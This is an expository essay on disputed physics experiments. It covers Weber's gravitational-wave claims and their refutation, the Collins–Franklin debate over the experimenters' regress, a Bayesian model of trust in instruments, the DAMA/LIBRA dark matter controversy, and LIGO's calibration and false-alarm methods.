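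Suppose each detector crosses its threshold 4,150 times a day, and the analyst divides the day into 864,000 intervals of a tenth of a second. Both detectors will then cross in the same interval by chance about 4,150²/864,000 times a day, or 20. One data set that Weber's group published in 1973 had a similar rate, with 414 chance coincidences in 20.8 days. A count of that size typically varies by √414, or about 20. Levine (2004), in *Early Gravity-Wave Detection Experiments, 1960-1975*, says that Weber claimed as many as seven gravitational-wave events a day. Over 20.8 days, seven a day would add 146 to the count at zero delay, about seven times the typical variation.

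An analyst can use this method without any theory of gravity. But an excess at zero delay shows only that the two records have something in common, which could come from the sky, the equipment or the computer program.

### What Weber claimed

Weber expected to find two or three events a year. In 1969 he reported 17 coincidences in 81 days between his detectors at Maryland and Argonne. Logan says Weber's statistical argument contained a very serious error, but that a correct analysis still gave more coincidences than chance would produce. In 1970, according to Physical Review Focus' *A Fleeting Detection of Gravitational Waves*, Weber claimed 311 coincidences in seven months.

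Franklin puts Weber's rate at about 1,000 times what physicists expected from general relativity. Weber estimated that a source at the centre of the galaxy, radiating equally in all directions, would have to turn the mass of 1,000 suns into gravitational waves every year. At that rate, a galaxy with the mass of 100 billion suns would last only 100 million years, but ours is about ten billion years old. Dennis Sciama, George Field and Martin Rees argued that a continuous loss of more than about 70 solar masses a year would have other effects in the galaxy, which astronomers did not see. These arguments did not prove that Weber's detectors were at fault, because the source might have been nearer, short-lived or sending its waves in a narrow beam. But Logan knew of no satisfactory model of such a source.

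Weber had evidence that the waves came from a particular direction. A bar responds best to waves that arrive from the side, so its response to a source fixed among the stars should rise and fall as the Earth turns. His data from February to July 1969 had one peak a day, when the centre of the galaxy was highest in the sky, and a minimum about twelve hours later. But gravitational waves, unlike light, pass through the Earth almost undiminished, so they should excite the bar just as strongly from below, giving a peak every twelve hours.

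In July 1970 Weber published data from May to December 1969 that had two daily peaks. According to *A brief history of gravitational wave research* (2016), he considered the directional effect larger than six standard deviations. He later improved his statistics by adding counts taken twelve hours apart, but this made it impossible to tell one daily peak from two. Franklin says the 24-hour pattern helped make Weber's claim credible at first but later disappeared.

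### Pulses of known energy

Weber's student Joel Sinsky was the first person to calibrate one of the bar detectors. He placed a smaller aluminium bar in a separate vacuum chamber about a foot from the detector and drove it with 2,000 volts so that it vibrated at the detector's frequency. The vibration slightly varied the gravitational pull between the two bars. The small bar stretched by about one part in 10,000, and the detector stretched in response by about one part in 10¹⁶.

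Sinsky's test, which took him about six years, showed that the detector could respond to very small changes in gravity. But he used a steady vibration, while Weber claimed to detect short pulses, so the test did not show how reliably Weber's analysis would find a pulse. Sinsky's signal also came from the ordinary gravitational attraction between nearby objects, not from a wave that had travelled through space.

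Weber's critics used electrical pulses as the known signal. They put a metal plate close to the end of a bar and applied a voltage for a few cycles, so that the electric force pulled on the bar in time with its natural vibration. They could calculate the energy of the pulse from the voltage, the number of cycles, the size and position of the plate, and the mass and frequency of the bar. The energy varies with the fourth power of the voltage. The calculation does not use general relativity, but the critics had to assume that a gravitational wave would set the bar ringing as the electric force did.

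At IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York, Levine and Garwin gave their bar 100 pulses at random times, each with three times the bar's thermal energy. Their usual computer program found 98 without information about the timing, so they had good reason to trust a record that showed no pulses. In 27 days of data from December 1973, comprising 41 million measurements, they found only one pulse well above the noise. If pulses as strong as the test pulses had arrived seven times a day, they should have found about 185, though they could have missed weaker ones.

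They also tested the rest of their system separately. They tested their programs on invented data until the programs returned the right answers. For several days they connected the recorder to a signal generator instead of the bar, and found about one large false pulse a day. They traced these pulses to a timing fault in the electronics and corrected it.

Weber and his critics analysed their data differently. An arrow can represent the bar's vibration. Its length is the size of the vibration, and its direction is the phase, or how far the bar is through its cycle. A pulse adds a second arrow to this one. The critics' linear algorithm predicts what the arrow would have been without the pulse and subtracts that from the new arrow, which leaves the arrow the pulse added.

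Weber's nonlinear algorithm used only the energy, which is proportional to the square of the arrow's length. Suppose the bar's arrow has length 1 and a pulse adds an arrow of length 0.5. If they point the same way, the combined length is 1.5, and the energy rises from 1 to 2.25. If they point in opposite directions, the combined length is 0.5, and the energy falls to 0.25. At one angle in between, the energy does not change. The linear algorithm gives 0.5 for the pulse at every angle, apart from noise.

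The calibration pulses supported this reasoning. According to Franklin, the critics could detect them with the linear algorithm, but neither Weber nor the critics could detect them with Weber's. Weber admitted that the linear algorithm was better for short pulses. The critics still had to rule out that they had missed his signals by analysing their data differently, so they also ran his algorithm on their data, and found no signals with either algorithm.

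### The searches that found nothing

*The Search for Gravitational Waves* lists experiments in Moscow, Yorktown Heights, Rochester, Bell Laboratories, Munich and Glasgow that failed to confirm Weber's detections. The first reports came from small or preliminary runs, and the detectors differed a good deal:

| Laboratory | Detector | What the physicists found |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow State University | Two 1.3-tonne bars | About 30 near-coincidences in 20 days, with very different waveforms at the two sites |
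| IBM, Yorktown Heights | One bar, first of 120 and later of 480 kilograms | One pulse well above the noise in 27 days |
| Bell Laboratories and Rochester | Matching 3.6-tonne bars at 710 hertz | No strong pulses in the first six weeks at Bell Laboratories, and a negative joint result |
| Glasgow | Two detectors, each about a third the mass of Weber's | One simultaneous event in six months, and no lasting excess at zero delay |
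| Munich, with Frascati in Italy | Two detectors almost identical to Weber's | No excess with either kind of algorithm |

Weber objected in January 1973 that nobody had repeated his experiment with similar or better equipment and data processing. The first IBM bar, for example, had a tenth the mass of his, so it would absorb much less energy from the same wave. Garwin had allowed for this. He estimated that Weber's pulses would have given the IBM bar two to three times the energy it had from heat, and that he and Levine should have detected 60 or 70 per cent of them. But these figures depended on Garwin's own estimate of how sensitive Weber's detectors were, which Weber did not accept.

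The Munich experiment was harder to dismiss because its designers had made it as similar to Weber's as possible. In their final report, in 1978, Peter Kafka and Lise Schnupp applied both a linear algorithm and an approximation of Weber's algorithm. As Franklin quotes them, the results did not give "the slightest hint of a simultaneous influence in both detectors". They added that if any kind of gravitational radiation had caused Weber's events, their own experiment should have shown them even more clearly. In 1974 Weber had said that only one other group, Munich–Frascati, had observed a statistically significant number of coincidences.

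Better detectors did not find his events either. Franklin describes a 440-day search, published in 1982, that recorded only one event clearly not caused by heat, and the experimenters thought it had a local source. *Terrestrial Laser Interferometers* (2021) reports that laser detectors, which eventually became far more sensitive than any bar, did not confirm events of the size Weber claimed.

### Errors in Weber's analysis

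Weber's critics still had to explain why he kept finding more coincidences at zero delay. Garwin described several errors in a December 1974 letter, which Physics Today published with Weber's reply as *Detection of gravity waves challenged*.

David Douglass of the University of Rochester had found an error in Weber's computer program. The program divided the data into records of 1,000 intervals, each a tenth of a second long. If one detector crossed its threshold in the first or last interval of a record, the program paired this with the other detector's next crossing, whenever that came, and counted the two as simultaneous. Douglass examined a four-day tape from Weber's 1973 data and found that this error had created nearly all of the supposedly real coincidences on it.

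Weber's group corrected the program within a week. Weber replied that the corrected rate for the tape was eight events a day, which agreed with his published data, and that physicists at other laboratories had confirmed this. He said two of those laboratories had at first made larger errors than his. He also said he had never relied only on computer analysis of one series of tapes, because he also had pen recordings and coincidences counted as they happened.

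Garwin also doubted the 1973 data because Weber's excess fell entirely within a single interval of a tenth of a second, and Weber's electronic filter responded too slowly for such precise timing. Levine simulated Weber's apparatus as well as he could from the published description. In the simulation, pulses that struck both bars together produced a broad hump in the delay histogram, because noise and the slow filter shifted the times at which the two outputs crossed their thresholds. If this simulation was right, neither gravitational waves nor anything else that shook both bars could have produced Weber's narrow peak.

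Weber had also compared data from Maryland and from Douglass's detector at Rochester, and reported an excess of 2.6 standard deviations. He found it at a delay of 1.2 seconds, which he thought was correct because the Rochester clock had a deliberate one-second offset and a small error. But one laboratory used Eastern Daylight Time and the other Greenwich Mean Time, so Weber had compared records taken four hours apart.

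No gravitational wave could have caused that excess. Chance would produce one at least as large about once in 200 comparisons, so it was not extraordinary. But Weber had been ready to treat it as evidence. He replied that he had never claimed this comparison as a positive result, and that after correcting the times he found an even larger excess.

Garwin also suspected that Weber chose his thresholds to produce the result he wanted. According to Garwin, Weber told a conference that when his group failed to find an excess, "we try harder". Weber said that Garwin had misreported him.

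Levine tested how large a false signal this sort of selection could produce. He generated two streams of random numbers, so there was no real signal to find, and divided them into 40 segments. For each segment he tried all nine combinations of three thresholds per stream and kept the one with the largest excess at zero delay. Chance should have produced 1,811 coincidences, with a standard deviation of 42. Levine got 258 more, an excess of about six standard deviations.

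Levine needed only a small gain in each segment. Chance would give about 45 coincidences per segment, with a standard deviation of 6.7. Choosing the best of nine combinations added an average of about 6.5, which nobody would notice in one segment. Over 40 segments these gains added up to 258, while the standard deviation grew only with the square root of the number of segments, from 6.7 to 42. Because he had selected for coincidences at zero delay, the counts at other delays stayed at the chance level, and the histogram showed a peak at zero delay that looked like a discovery.

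Levine's simulation showed that selecting thresholds could create a signal like Weber's, but not that Weber had selected his thresholds this way. Kafka produced the same effect with real data. Physical Review Focus says that Weber did not define his thresholds consistently or precisely, and Levine concluded in 2004 that Weber's events were artefacts of "extremely hands-on" data analysis.

### Weber's defences

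In 1970 Weber had suggested that his bars might be more sensitive than anyone had calculated. The metal might store energy in unstable arrangements, and a weak gravitational wave might release it, as a small push can start an avalanche. If so, his signals would not have required such enormous sources.

Ronald Drever and colleagues at Glasgow tested this idea on their own detector. They sent in pulses too weak to register, to see whether stored energy would make them detectable, but none became detectable in two months. They also sent in five equal pulses in a row, each strong enough to register. If the first pulses released most of the stored energy, the later ones should have looked smaller, but the pulse heights did not change significantly. The group concluded that there was no important amplification in their detector.

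This was good evidence against stored energy in ordinary aluminium detectors. But Weber had proposed that gravitational waves release the energy, and Drever used artificial pulses in a different detector. Nobody had a known gravitational wave, so nobody could test whether one would release energy that an artificial pulse did not. Weber also did not explain why the same amplification failed to produce signals in his critics' detectors.

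Weber and his colleagues published a longer defence in 1976. They argued that real gravitational-wave pulses last longer than the critics expected, and that the nonlinear algorithm was better at finding such pulses. One strong excitation could make the output cross the threshold several times while the bar kept ringing, so the nonlinear algorithm might count several coincidences where the linear one counted one. In some long stretches of data, they found an excess of more than four standard deviations with the nonlinear algorithm and essentially none with the linear one.

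Levine replied that noise would also cause repeated crossings, so counting them would not help distinguish a signal from noise. Drever had looked for longer pulses and found none, and the Munich group had found nothing with an algorithm close to Weber's.

Weber's best answer to the charge that he had chosen his threshold to produce a signal was to analyse nine days of data from December 1973 at several thresholds. The lowest threshold gave about 10,000 chance coincidences and an excess of 2.1 standard deviations, or roughly 210 extra coincidences. Two higher thresholds gave 1,069 and 62 chance coincidences, each with an excess of 3.0 standard deviations, or roughly 98 and 24 extra coincidences. The excess therefore did not depend on choosing one particular threshold.

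These results are not fully independent, because they all come from the same nine days. The strongest crossings count at every threshold, so a chance excess among them can appear in all the results. The IBM bar was also running on those days, but its only pulse well above the noise that month came on 12 December, before they began. This is evidence against the few strong pulses that Weber thought caused repeated crossings, but not against pulses too weak to stand out in a single, lighter bar.

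In 1977 Weber described other precautions against bias. In 1972 he had stopped taking part directly in the data reduction, and his group had compared computer and human analyses and shown that it could detect false signals added to the data. Franklin found that by 1981 other authors had cited Weber's 1976 and 1977 defences only seven times, and that nobody had tried to answer them. Another detector could not have settled the question about thresholds, because physicists who find no signal have nothing to compare at different thresholds. Franklin suggests that the only way to check might have been for another physicist to reanalyse Weber's data.

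## What to do when the parties dispute the test itself

Weber accepted electrical pulses as a fair test of a gravitational-wave detector. This hurt his case, because his critics' method of analysis found the pulses and his own did not. Collins argues that Weber could have defended his claim for longer by rejecting the test. A substitute signal tests an instrument only if the instrument responds to it as it would to the real signal. When nobody has observed the real signal, nobody can compare the two responses, so a determined scientist can keep asking why anyone should accept the substitute.

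### Collins's argument

Weber could have objected that nobody knew whether an electrical pulse and a gravitational wave would set a bar ringing in the same way. Sinsky had used gravity instead of electricity, shaking a detector with the attraction of a small vibrating bar, and other physicists, including a group at Frascati in Italy, built rotating dumb-bells for the same purpose. Collins says Weber could have rejected these devices too, because they relied on the ordinary attraction of a nearby mass. He adds that a theory Weber held in 1984 seems to rule them out as substitutes for gravitational waves.

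In many laboratories the problem hardly arises. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, the physicist and historian Allan Franklin retells a case from Collins's fieldwork. A scientist named Harrison had great difficulty building two lasers of a type he had worked with before, even though he knew the experts. But he could always tell whether he had succeeded, because a working laser could vaporise concrete, whereas nobody had a comparable test for a gravitational-wave detector.

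Collins concludes that the negative results did not force physicists to reject Weber's claim, because they could have decided that the critics' experiments were unsound instead. *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement* (Franklin and Collins, 2016) records that other physicists had criticised five of the six attempts to repeat Weber's work. In Collins's account, the dispute ended partly because some scientists worked hard to get agreement on which experiments were competent. He gives the largest role to Garwin, whose forceful attacks encouraged physicists with negative results to blame Weber's experiment instead of their own.

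### Franklin's reply

Franklin thinks the physicists reached their verdict by reasoning from evidence. They calibrated their detectors, ran Weber's algorithm on their own data, and found mistakes in his analysis. Franklin also considers the case unusual. He says that the surrogate signal is clearly adequate in most experiments, and that physicists work hard to show it is adequate when there is doubt.

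Much of the evidence against Weber did not depend on a surrogate signal. Even if he had rejected every calibration pulse, he would still have had to explain the error in his computer program and his comparison of records taken four hours apart. These mistakes weakened his evidence for the waves, but they could not show that the waves were absent. To show that, his critics had to know that their own detectors would have registered the waves, and they relied on the pulses to establish this. Collins's argument therefore applies to the critics' negative results but not to Weber's errors.

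Rejecting the electrical pulses as a test would not have helped Weber much against the Munich group either. If gravitational waves shook his bars in some way that the pulses did not, they should also have shaken the almost identical bars in Munich.

Franklin makes a more doubtful claim in the *Notes*, that disagreement with numerous other results can be enough reason to distrust a result, even if scientists haven't found its exact error. This reasoning can go wrong. In the 1960s, a biologist who saw no mesosomes was right even though his finding disagreed with numerous other results.

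Franklin and Collins used sources that give different impressions of Garwin's influence. Franklin worked largely from published papers. In the proceedings of a 1974 conference in Tel Aviv, Tyson's account of Garwin's experiment takes up a quarter of a page in a 56-page panel discussion of gravitational waves, which suggests the experiment did not dominate the formal discussion. Collins interviewed the scientists during the dispute, and some of Weber's critics later made remarks to Franklin that were much harsher than anything they had published. A historian who read only the papers could easily underestimate how much pressure Weber's colleagues put on one another.

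### What they now agree on

In *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999), Franklin describes Collins as well known for scepticism about experimental results. Collins answers that Franklin has misread him. He claims that data do not settle a dispute in the short term while some scientists are willing to argue for another interpretation. He does not claim that Weber's critics behaved irrationally, or that nobody can replicate an experiment.

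Collins himself at first thought he was showing that the physical world was a social construct, but by 1981 he had decided that nobody could prove this. He now holds, as a rule of method, that a sociologist explaining why scientists came to believe something should not answer "because it is true", since that answer ends the inquiry. The rule leaves open whether nature forces scientists to the right conclusion in the long run. He adds that since the detection of gravitational waves in 2015, physicists can judge an experiment by its outcome, much as Harrison could judge his laser.

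In their joint chapter, Franklin and Collins agree that social processes play some part in whether scientific results are accepted. They still differ over whether to rely on interviews or published papers, and over what particular physicists intended. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* combines their positions by arguing that experimental evidence alone may not have forced a resolution, but that physicists also had reasons to trust some experimenters more than others, and that such reasons are evidence too. For example, someone who learned that Weber had mixed up two time zones could reasonably become more cautious about his other results.

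Benoît Godin and Yves Gingras (2002), in *The experimenters' regress*, question how special the regress is by connecting it with scepticism and argumentation. The ancient sceptics described a similar circle, in which people need a criterion to tell true claims from false ones, but must already know some true claims to know that the criterion is good. Scientists, like everyone else, manage without completely escaping this circle by accepting good arguments that fall short of proof.

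The strict separation that Franklin wants between calibration and result is also hard to find in some modern experiments. At the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, physicists measure the mass of the top quark from jets, which are sprays of particles. They learn how their detector responds to jets partly from the same collisions. Top quarks decay into W bosons, among other things, and earlier experiments put the mass of the W at about 80.4 gigaelectronvolts (GeV, a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass). If the jets from W bosons seem to give 78.8 GeV, physicists can raise their jet energies by 2 per cent, which also changes the top quark's mass. Calibration and measurement are therefore not independent here, but this is not the experimenter's regress, because the mass of the W comes from other experiments and the top quark's mass can still come out at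 any value.

### The regress in numbers

*Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, gives a simple model of what a person should believe after a report from an instrument that may be unreliable. Before the report, she gives probability h to a hypothesis H (for example, that detectable gravitational waves reach the Earth) and probability r to the instrument's being reliable. A reliable instrument gives a positive reading if H is true and a negative one if H is false. An unreliable instrument gives a positive reading with probability a whether or not H is true, so with a = 0.5 it is equivalent to tossing a fair coin.

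If H is true, the probability of a positive reading is r + a(1 − r), because the instrument may be reliable or may be right by luck. If H is false, a positive reading can come only from an unreliable instrument, with probability a(1 − r). Bayes's rule then gives

P(H | positive) = h(r + a(1 − r)) / (hr + a(1 − r)).

The reading also changes her trust in the instrument:

P(reliable | positive) = hr / (hr + a(1 − r)).

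Suppose a sceptic with h = 0.1 thinks the instrument is as likely to be reliable as not, so r = 0.5, and that a = 0.5. A positive reading raises her belief in the waves from 0.1 to 0.075/0.3, or 0.25. Her trust in the instrument falls from 0.5 to 0.05/0.3, or 0.17, because it gave an answer she thought unlikely. For a believer with h = 0.9 and the same r and a, trust would rise from 0.5 to 0.64. In this model, a positive reading raises trust if h is greater than a and lowers it if h is less.

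This is much of what Collins describes. People judge the instrument partly by whether it gives the result they expect, and the model implies that they are right to. But their reasoning is not completely circular, since the reading has raised even the sceptic's belief in the waves. It can raise her belief much further if the instrument is checked first. If calibration has already brought her r up to 0.95, the same positive reading takes her belief from 0.1 to 0.0975/0.12, or 0.81.

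Weber's supporters faced the opposite case, a negative reading from someone else's detector. A person who began 90 per cent sure of the waves would still be 75 per cent sure after that reading if r = 0.5, but only 19 per cent sure if r = 0.95. Rejecting the calibration would therefore have protected Weber's claim considerably.

It would have protected the claim only partly. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the pulses resemble gravitational waves. If they do, the detector's success with them makes r 0.95, and if they don't, r stays at 0.5. Her overall r is 0.725, and the negative reading leaves her 59 per cent sure. Doubt about the surrogate weakens the evidence from calibration but does not eliminate it.

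In the model, a reliable instrument never errs and an unreliable one's readings carry no information, although real instruments fall between the two. The model also requires r to be the same whether or not H is true. Weber's idea about stored energy breaks this assumption, because it implied both that waves were reaching his bars and that artificial pulses were a poor guide to how the bars would respond. The parties also have to agree on a. With h = 0.1 and r = 0.5, a positive reading raises belief to 0.55 if a is 0.1, but only to 0.18 if a is 1. An analyst who keeps trying thresholds until a signal appears pushes a towards 1.

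### DAMA/LIBRA and the other detectors

Physicists have had a similar dispute over dark matter, unseen matter that makes up about 27 per cent of the universe's energy content, according to cosmological observations. In 1997 the DAMA collaboration reported signs of it in sodium iodide crystals, which flash faintly when a particle strikes them. The collaboration worked under 1,400 metres of rock at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. Its later detector, DAMA/LIBRA, had about 250 kilograms of these crystals.

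The claim rests on a yearly rhythm. The Sun moves through the galaxy, and the Earth goes round the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second. In early June the Earth's motion adds most to the Sun's, so dark matter particles should hit the crystals slightly more often than in December. The physicists therefore fit their count rate, after subtracting its average, to the curve

S(t) = Sₘ cos(2π(t − t₀)/T),

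where T is one year and t₀ is 2 June. Sₘ is the size of the swing. For flashes with energies from 1 to 6 kiloelectronvolts (keV), DAMA/LIBRA's value is 0.0105 ± 0.0011 counts per day per kilogram per keV. That comes to about 13 extra flashes a day in early June, and 13 fewer in early December.

Bernabei, Belli and colleagues (2026) report a signal of 13.9 standard deviations in this energy range and say that no known systematic effect can account for it (*Model-independent results from DAMA/LIBRA-phase2-empowered*). A signal that strong is not a chance fluctuation. But an unknown seasonal effect in the laboratory could also return every year, and more years of data would increase its statistical significance too.

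Detectors made of other materials do not support DAMA's claim. In *Dark Matter Searches with Sodium Iodide Detectors*, Martinez, Maruyama and Sarsa (2026), who are members of two rival experiments, write that xenon detectors are now more than ten million times as sensitive as DAMA's and have found no evidence of dark matter. In *Have we finally found dark matter?*, Howlett reported in September 2026 that the largest search had detected one unexplained particle, but a single particle cannot confirm a yearly swing.

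These negative results contradict DAMA's signal only under some assumption about how dark matter acts on different nuclei. A particle passes on energy most efficiently to a nucleus of similar mass, so a light dark matter particle would disturb sodium more than xenon, which is nearly six times as heavy. Dark matter might also act on a nucleus's spin, which all the sodium and iodine nuclei in DAMA's crystals have. The speeds of dark matter particles in our part of the galaxy are also uncertain. The DAMA collaboration has argued that, given these uncertainties, its signal still fits a dark matter particle.

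Other physicists tested these explanations. A Korean experiment, KIMS, used about 100 kilograms of caesium iodide to see whether iodine was responsible, and in 2007 it ruled out particles heavier than 20 GeV. Detectors containing fluorine and xenon ruled out the simplest forces that depend on spin. Heikinheimo, Sassi and colleagues (2026), in *DAMA/LIBRA dark matter signal*, varied the type of interaction, the particles' speeds and the response of the crystals. They still found a strong conflict with the other detectors, but someone can always propose a model they did not include.

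### Two detectors made of the same material

COSINE-100 in South Korea and ANAIS-112 in Spain avoided this objection by using sodium iodide too. If dark matter causes DAMA's signal, the same material should show the same swing anywhere on Earth, whatever the particle is. COSINE-100 ran from 2016 to 2023 with 61 kilograms of usable crystals, and ANAIS-112 ran from 2017 to January 2026 with 112.5 kilograms.

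Neither is a perfect copy. The other teams could not match the purity of DAMA's crystals, which contain much less radioactive lead, so ordinary radioactivity causes more flashes in their detectors. In ANAIS-112, a swing of DAMA's size would add about six flashes a day in June to a background of roughly 1,800. To have a chance of finding it, the physicists had to collect data for years and model how the background declined.

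To check that their analysis could find such a swing, Carlin, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Annual Modulation Dark Matter Search with COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112*, simulated about 10,000 runs containing a signal of DAMA's size. On average, the analysis recovered its size to within about 4 per cent. Then they combined six years of real data from each detector:

| Energy range | DAMA/LIBRA's swing | COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112 combined | Conflict with DAMA/LIBRA |
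|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 keV | 0.0105 ± 0.0011 | 0.0005 ± 0.0019 | 4.7 standard deviations |
| 2–6 keV | 0.0102 ± 0.0008 | 0.0027 ± 0.0021 | 3.5 standard deviations |

Both combined values are consistent with no swing. *Search for Annual Modulation in Combined ANAIS 112 and COSINE 100 Data* (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different statistical method.

### The remaining objections

The simulated runs tested the analysis but not how the crystals respond, which is the subject of the most serious remaining objection. That objection resembles the one Collins offered Weber. Physicists usually calibrate these crystals with gamma rays, which give energy to electrons. Many kinds of dark matter would strike nuclei instead, and a struck nucleus makes less light than an electron with the same energy. The quenching factor is the ratio of these two amounts of light. The DAMA collaboration measured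 it as 0.30 for sodium in 1996, while the ANAIS team found about 0.21 for its own crystals, and most other recent measurements are also lower than DAMA's.

If both figures are right, the crystals differ. A sodium nucleus that recoils with 10 keV would register as 3 keV in DAMA/LIBRA and 2.1 keV in ANAIS-112, so the two teams would have to look for the same collisions at different measured energies. To allow for this, the ANAIS team searched between about 1.3 and 4 keV, which corresponds to DAMA's range of 2 to 6 keV. It again found no swing, in conflict with DAMA's signal by 4.2 standard deviations. The team could not do the same for all of the range from 1 to 6 keV, because the bottom of that range corresponds to about 0.7 keV in ANAIS-112 and its analysis begins at 1 keV.

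Martinez and colleagues conclude that quenching cannot explain why DAMA/LIBRA has a swing and the other two detectors do not. But *COSINE-100 Full Dataset Challenges the Annual Modulation Signal of DAMA/LIBRA* (2024) leaves unresolved whether DAMA's crystals really have higher quenching factors. In principle, quenching could help hide a signal. Dark matter collisions that deposit very little energy should be most common in December, so a December peak from one element could cancel a June peak from the other. With different quenching factors, this might happen in the two newer detectors but not in DAMA/LIBRA. Busoni, Cornell and colleagues (2026) investigate this possibility in *DAMA/LIBRA and dark matter*, and describe it in their subtitle as a "contrived cancellation".

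The agreement between COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112 does little to answer this objection, because one company made both sets of crystals from similar powders. If their crystals differ from DAMA's, both sets probably differ in the same way.

DAMA's critics cannot yet explain what causes the swing. One possible cause is the collaboration's practice of subtracting the average count rate separately for each year. If the background steadily falls, each year starts above its average and ends below it, which leaves a false yearly pattern. When the COSINE-100 team analysed its own data in a similar way, it got a swing about as large as DAMA's, but with the highs and lows reversed. To produce DAMA's swing this way, the background would have to keep rising, but radioactive contamination normally decays. DAMA has not made its data public, so other physicists cannot repeat its analysis to look for another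 cause.

The same-material experiments have made dark matter a poor explanation of DAMA's signal. Anyone who defends it now has to suppose both that DAMA's crystals are unusual and that the difference happens to hide the signal in the other detectors. This is still possible, as Collins would expect, but it is a much narrower defense than DAMA's supporters had when the only negative results came from other materials.

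### Agreeing on the test before the run

In the Bayesian model, a reading can change people's trust in the instrument by different amounts, or even in opposite directions, depending on how strongly they believed H beforehand. The two sides should therefore agree on the instrument's reliability before anyone sees the reading. They should write down which surrogate signal they accept, how large an effect the claim predicts, where in the data it should appear, and what result would count as a failure.

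*Snowmass2021 Cosmic Frontier White Paper* (2022) states that ANAIS, a dark matter experiment, aimed to confirm or refute DAMA's result and had adopted a blind protocol for its analysis. It also predicted that six years of data would give a sensitivity of more than four standard deviations. In *Towards a robust model-independent test of the DAMA/LIBRA dark matter signal* (2025), Amaré, Apilluelo and colleagues reported a conflict with DAMA's signal at four standard deviations. Because the team had announced its aim and expected sensitivity beforehand, nobody could say that it had chosen the standard to fit the result. But such an announcement commits only the people who make it. The claimants also need to say what would change their minds, including which energy range matters, or each side can later quote whichever range suits it.

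The critics should then copy the disputed instrument wherever a difference could serve as an excuse to dismiss their result, as the Munich group did with Weber's bars. Before building anything, they can ask the claimants which differences would matter. If the critics cannot copy a part, both sides can measure their own versions of it in the same way. For DAMA, this would mean putting one of its crystals and one from ANAIS-112 in the same neutron beam and comparing their quenching factors. DAMA/LIBRA stopped taking data in December 2024, and Reindl (2026) says it has since been decommissioned. Amaré and colleagues say the comparison may require further study of DAMA's crystals, which will be possible only if someone has kept them in good condition.

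A close copy can repeat the original's mistakes. If ANAIS-112 had found the same swing, a fault common to all sodium iodide detectors might have produced it, and physicists would have needed a different kind of instrument to find out. But a copy can also differ from the original in ways that help expose an artefact. DM-Ice17, a small sodium iodide detector, was buried 2,500 metres deep in the ice at the South Pole, where the seasons are reversed. An effect of summer weather should peak there in December, while a dark matter signal should still peak in June. With only 17 kilograms of crystals and too much background, DM-Ice17 could not test DAMA's claim, but it showed that such a detector can work in the ice.

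## Measuring false alarms and blinding the analysts: LIGO

Physicists who announce their standard before a run still need to know how often noise alone would meet it. Between Weber's first claims and 2015, several groups with more sensitive detectors than his claimed to have detected gravitational waves, and other physicists rejected every claim. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has detectors at Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana. Its physicists had practised on fake signals hidden in their data. They tuned their analysis on earlier data and measured false alarms with a more elaborate version of Weber's delay histogram. On 14 September 2015 both detectors recorded GW150914, a signal that nearly all physicists now accept as the first direct detection of gravitational waves.

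### How the detectors work

Each detector is a much larger and more sensitive version of the apparatus that Michelson and Morley used. A laser beam splits in two, travels along two arms at right angles, reflects from mirrors and recombines. The physicists adjust the arms so that the two beams almost cancel where they meet. If one arm becomes slightly longer than the other, the amount of cancellation changes, and a light sensor registers the change in brightness.

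The strength of a gravitational wave is its strain, which is the difference in length it makes between the detector's two arms, divided by the length of one arm. GW150914 had a peak strain of 10⁻²¹ and the arms are 4 kilometres long, so the difference was 10⁻²¹ × 4,000 m, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ m, about one 200th of the radius of a proton (Abbott 2016, *GW150914*). The atoms in a mirror jiggle by much more than this distance, but the laser spot covers so many of them that their separate motions largely average out.

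Light bounces back and forth in each arm, which multiplies a gravitational wave's effect on the light by about 300. Other mirrors send escaping light back in, so a 20-watt laser keeps about 100 kilowatts circulating in each arm, and the extra photons reduce the shot noise. The mirrors weigh 40 kilograms and hang from four-stage pendulums on platforms that counteract vibration. Above 10 cycles a second, this system reduces the ground motion that reaches the mirrors by a factor of ten billion, about a thousand times more than Weber's layers of iron and rubber did.

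### Calibrating the detectors with light

Like Weber, LIGO's physicists could not produce a known gravitational wave. They calibrate each detector by bouncing a second laser off a mirror at the end of an arm and varying that laser's brightness. Light of power P that bounces straight back exerts a force F = 2P/c, where c is the speed of light. If the force varies f times a second, a freely hanging mirror of mass m moves by x = F/(mω²), where ω = 2πf.

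Suppose the power rises and falls by a hundredth of a watt, 100 times a second. The force varies by about 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ newtons, and a 40-kilogram mirror moves by 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹/(40 × 628²), or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, which is about the size of the effect of GW150914. By comparing the known movement with the detector's output at many frequencies, the physicists learn how to convert one into the other. The uncertainty is less than 10 per cent. They check the result with two other methods, one based on the main laser's wavelength and the other on a radio-frequency oscillator.

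This calculation uses the laws of light and motion, not general relativity. But the calibration laser pushes one mirror, while a gravitational wave should stretch one arm and shorten the other. The calibration shows how the output depends on the difference in arm length. Relativity predicts that a wave changes this difference by hL, and someone with a rival theory could dispute that, as Collins thinks Weber could have disputed his critics' use of electrical pulses for calibration. A calibration error would matter less. If it made the wave seem 10 per cent too strong, the source would seem about 10 per cent too close, but the error would not make a source appear where there was none.

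Physicists can also move the mirrors in the pattern that relativity predicts for a particular event, such as a collision of two black holes. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (2016) describes these hardware injections, which test the detector and the software together.

### Counting false alarms

The signal GW150914 reached Livingston first and Hanford about 7 milliseconds later. This delay is consistent with a gravitational wave, which takes at most 10 milliseconds to travel between the two sites. Over a fifth of a second, the signal grew stronger and its frequency rose from 35 to 150 cycles a second. Physicists call this pattern a chirp and expect it from two massive objects that spiral together and merge.

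The physicists needed a record of noise alone to measure how often it would produce such a pair of signals, but nothing can shield a detector from gravitational waves. In *GW150914*, Abbott, Abbott and colleagues (2016) therefore shifted one detector's record in time by multiples of a tenth of a second, as in Weber's delay histogram.

LIGO's analysts had 16 days of good data from both detectors. Sixteen days contain about 13.8 million tenths of a second, so they could shift one detector's data relative to the other's by about that many different amounts, each giving another 16 days of purely accidental coincidences. Together these amounted to 608,000 years of noise, which contained no coincidence as strong as GW150914.

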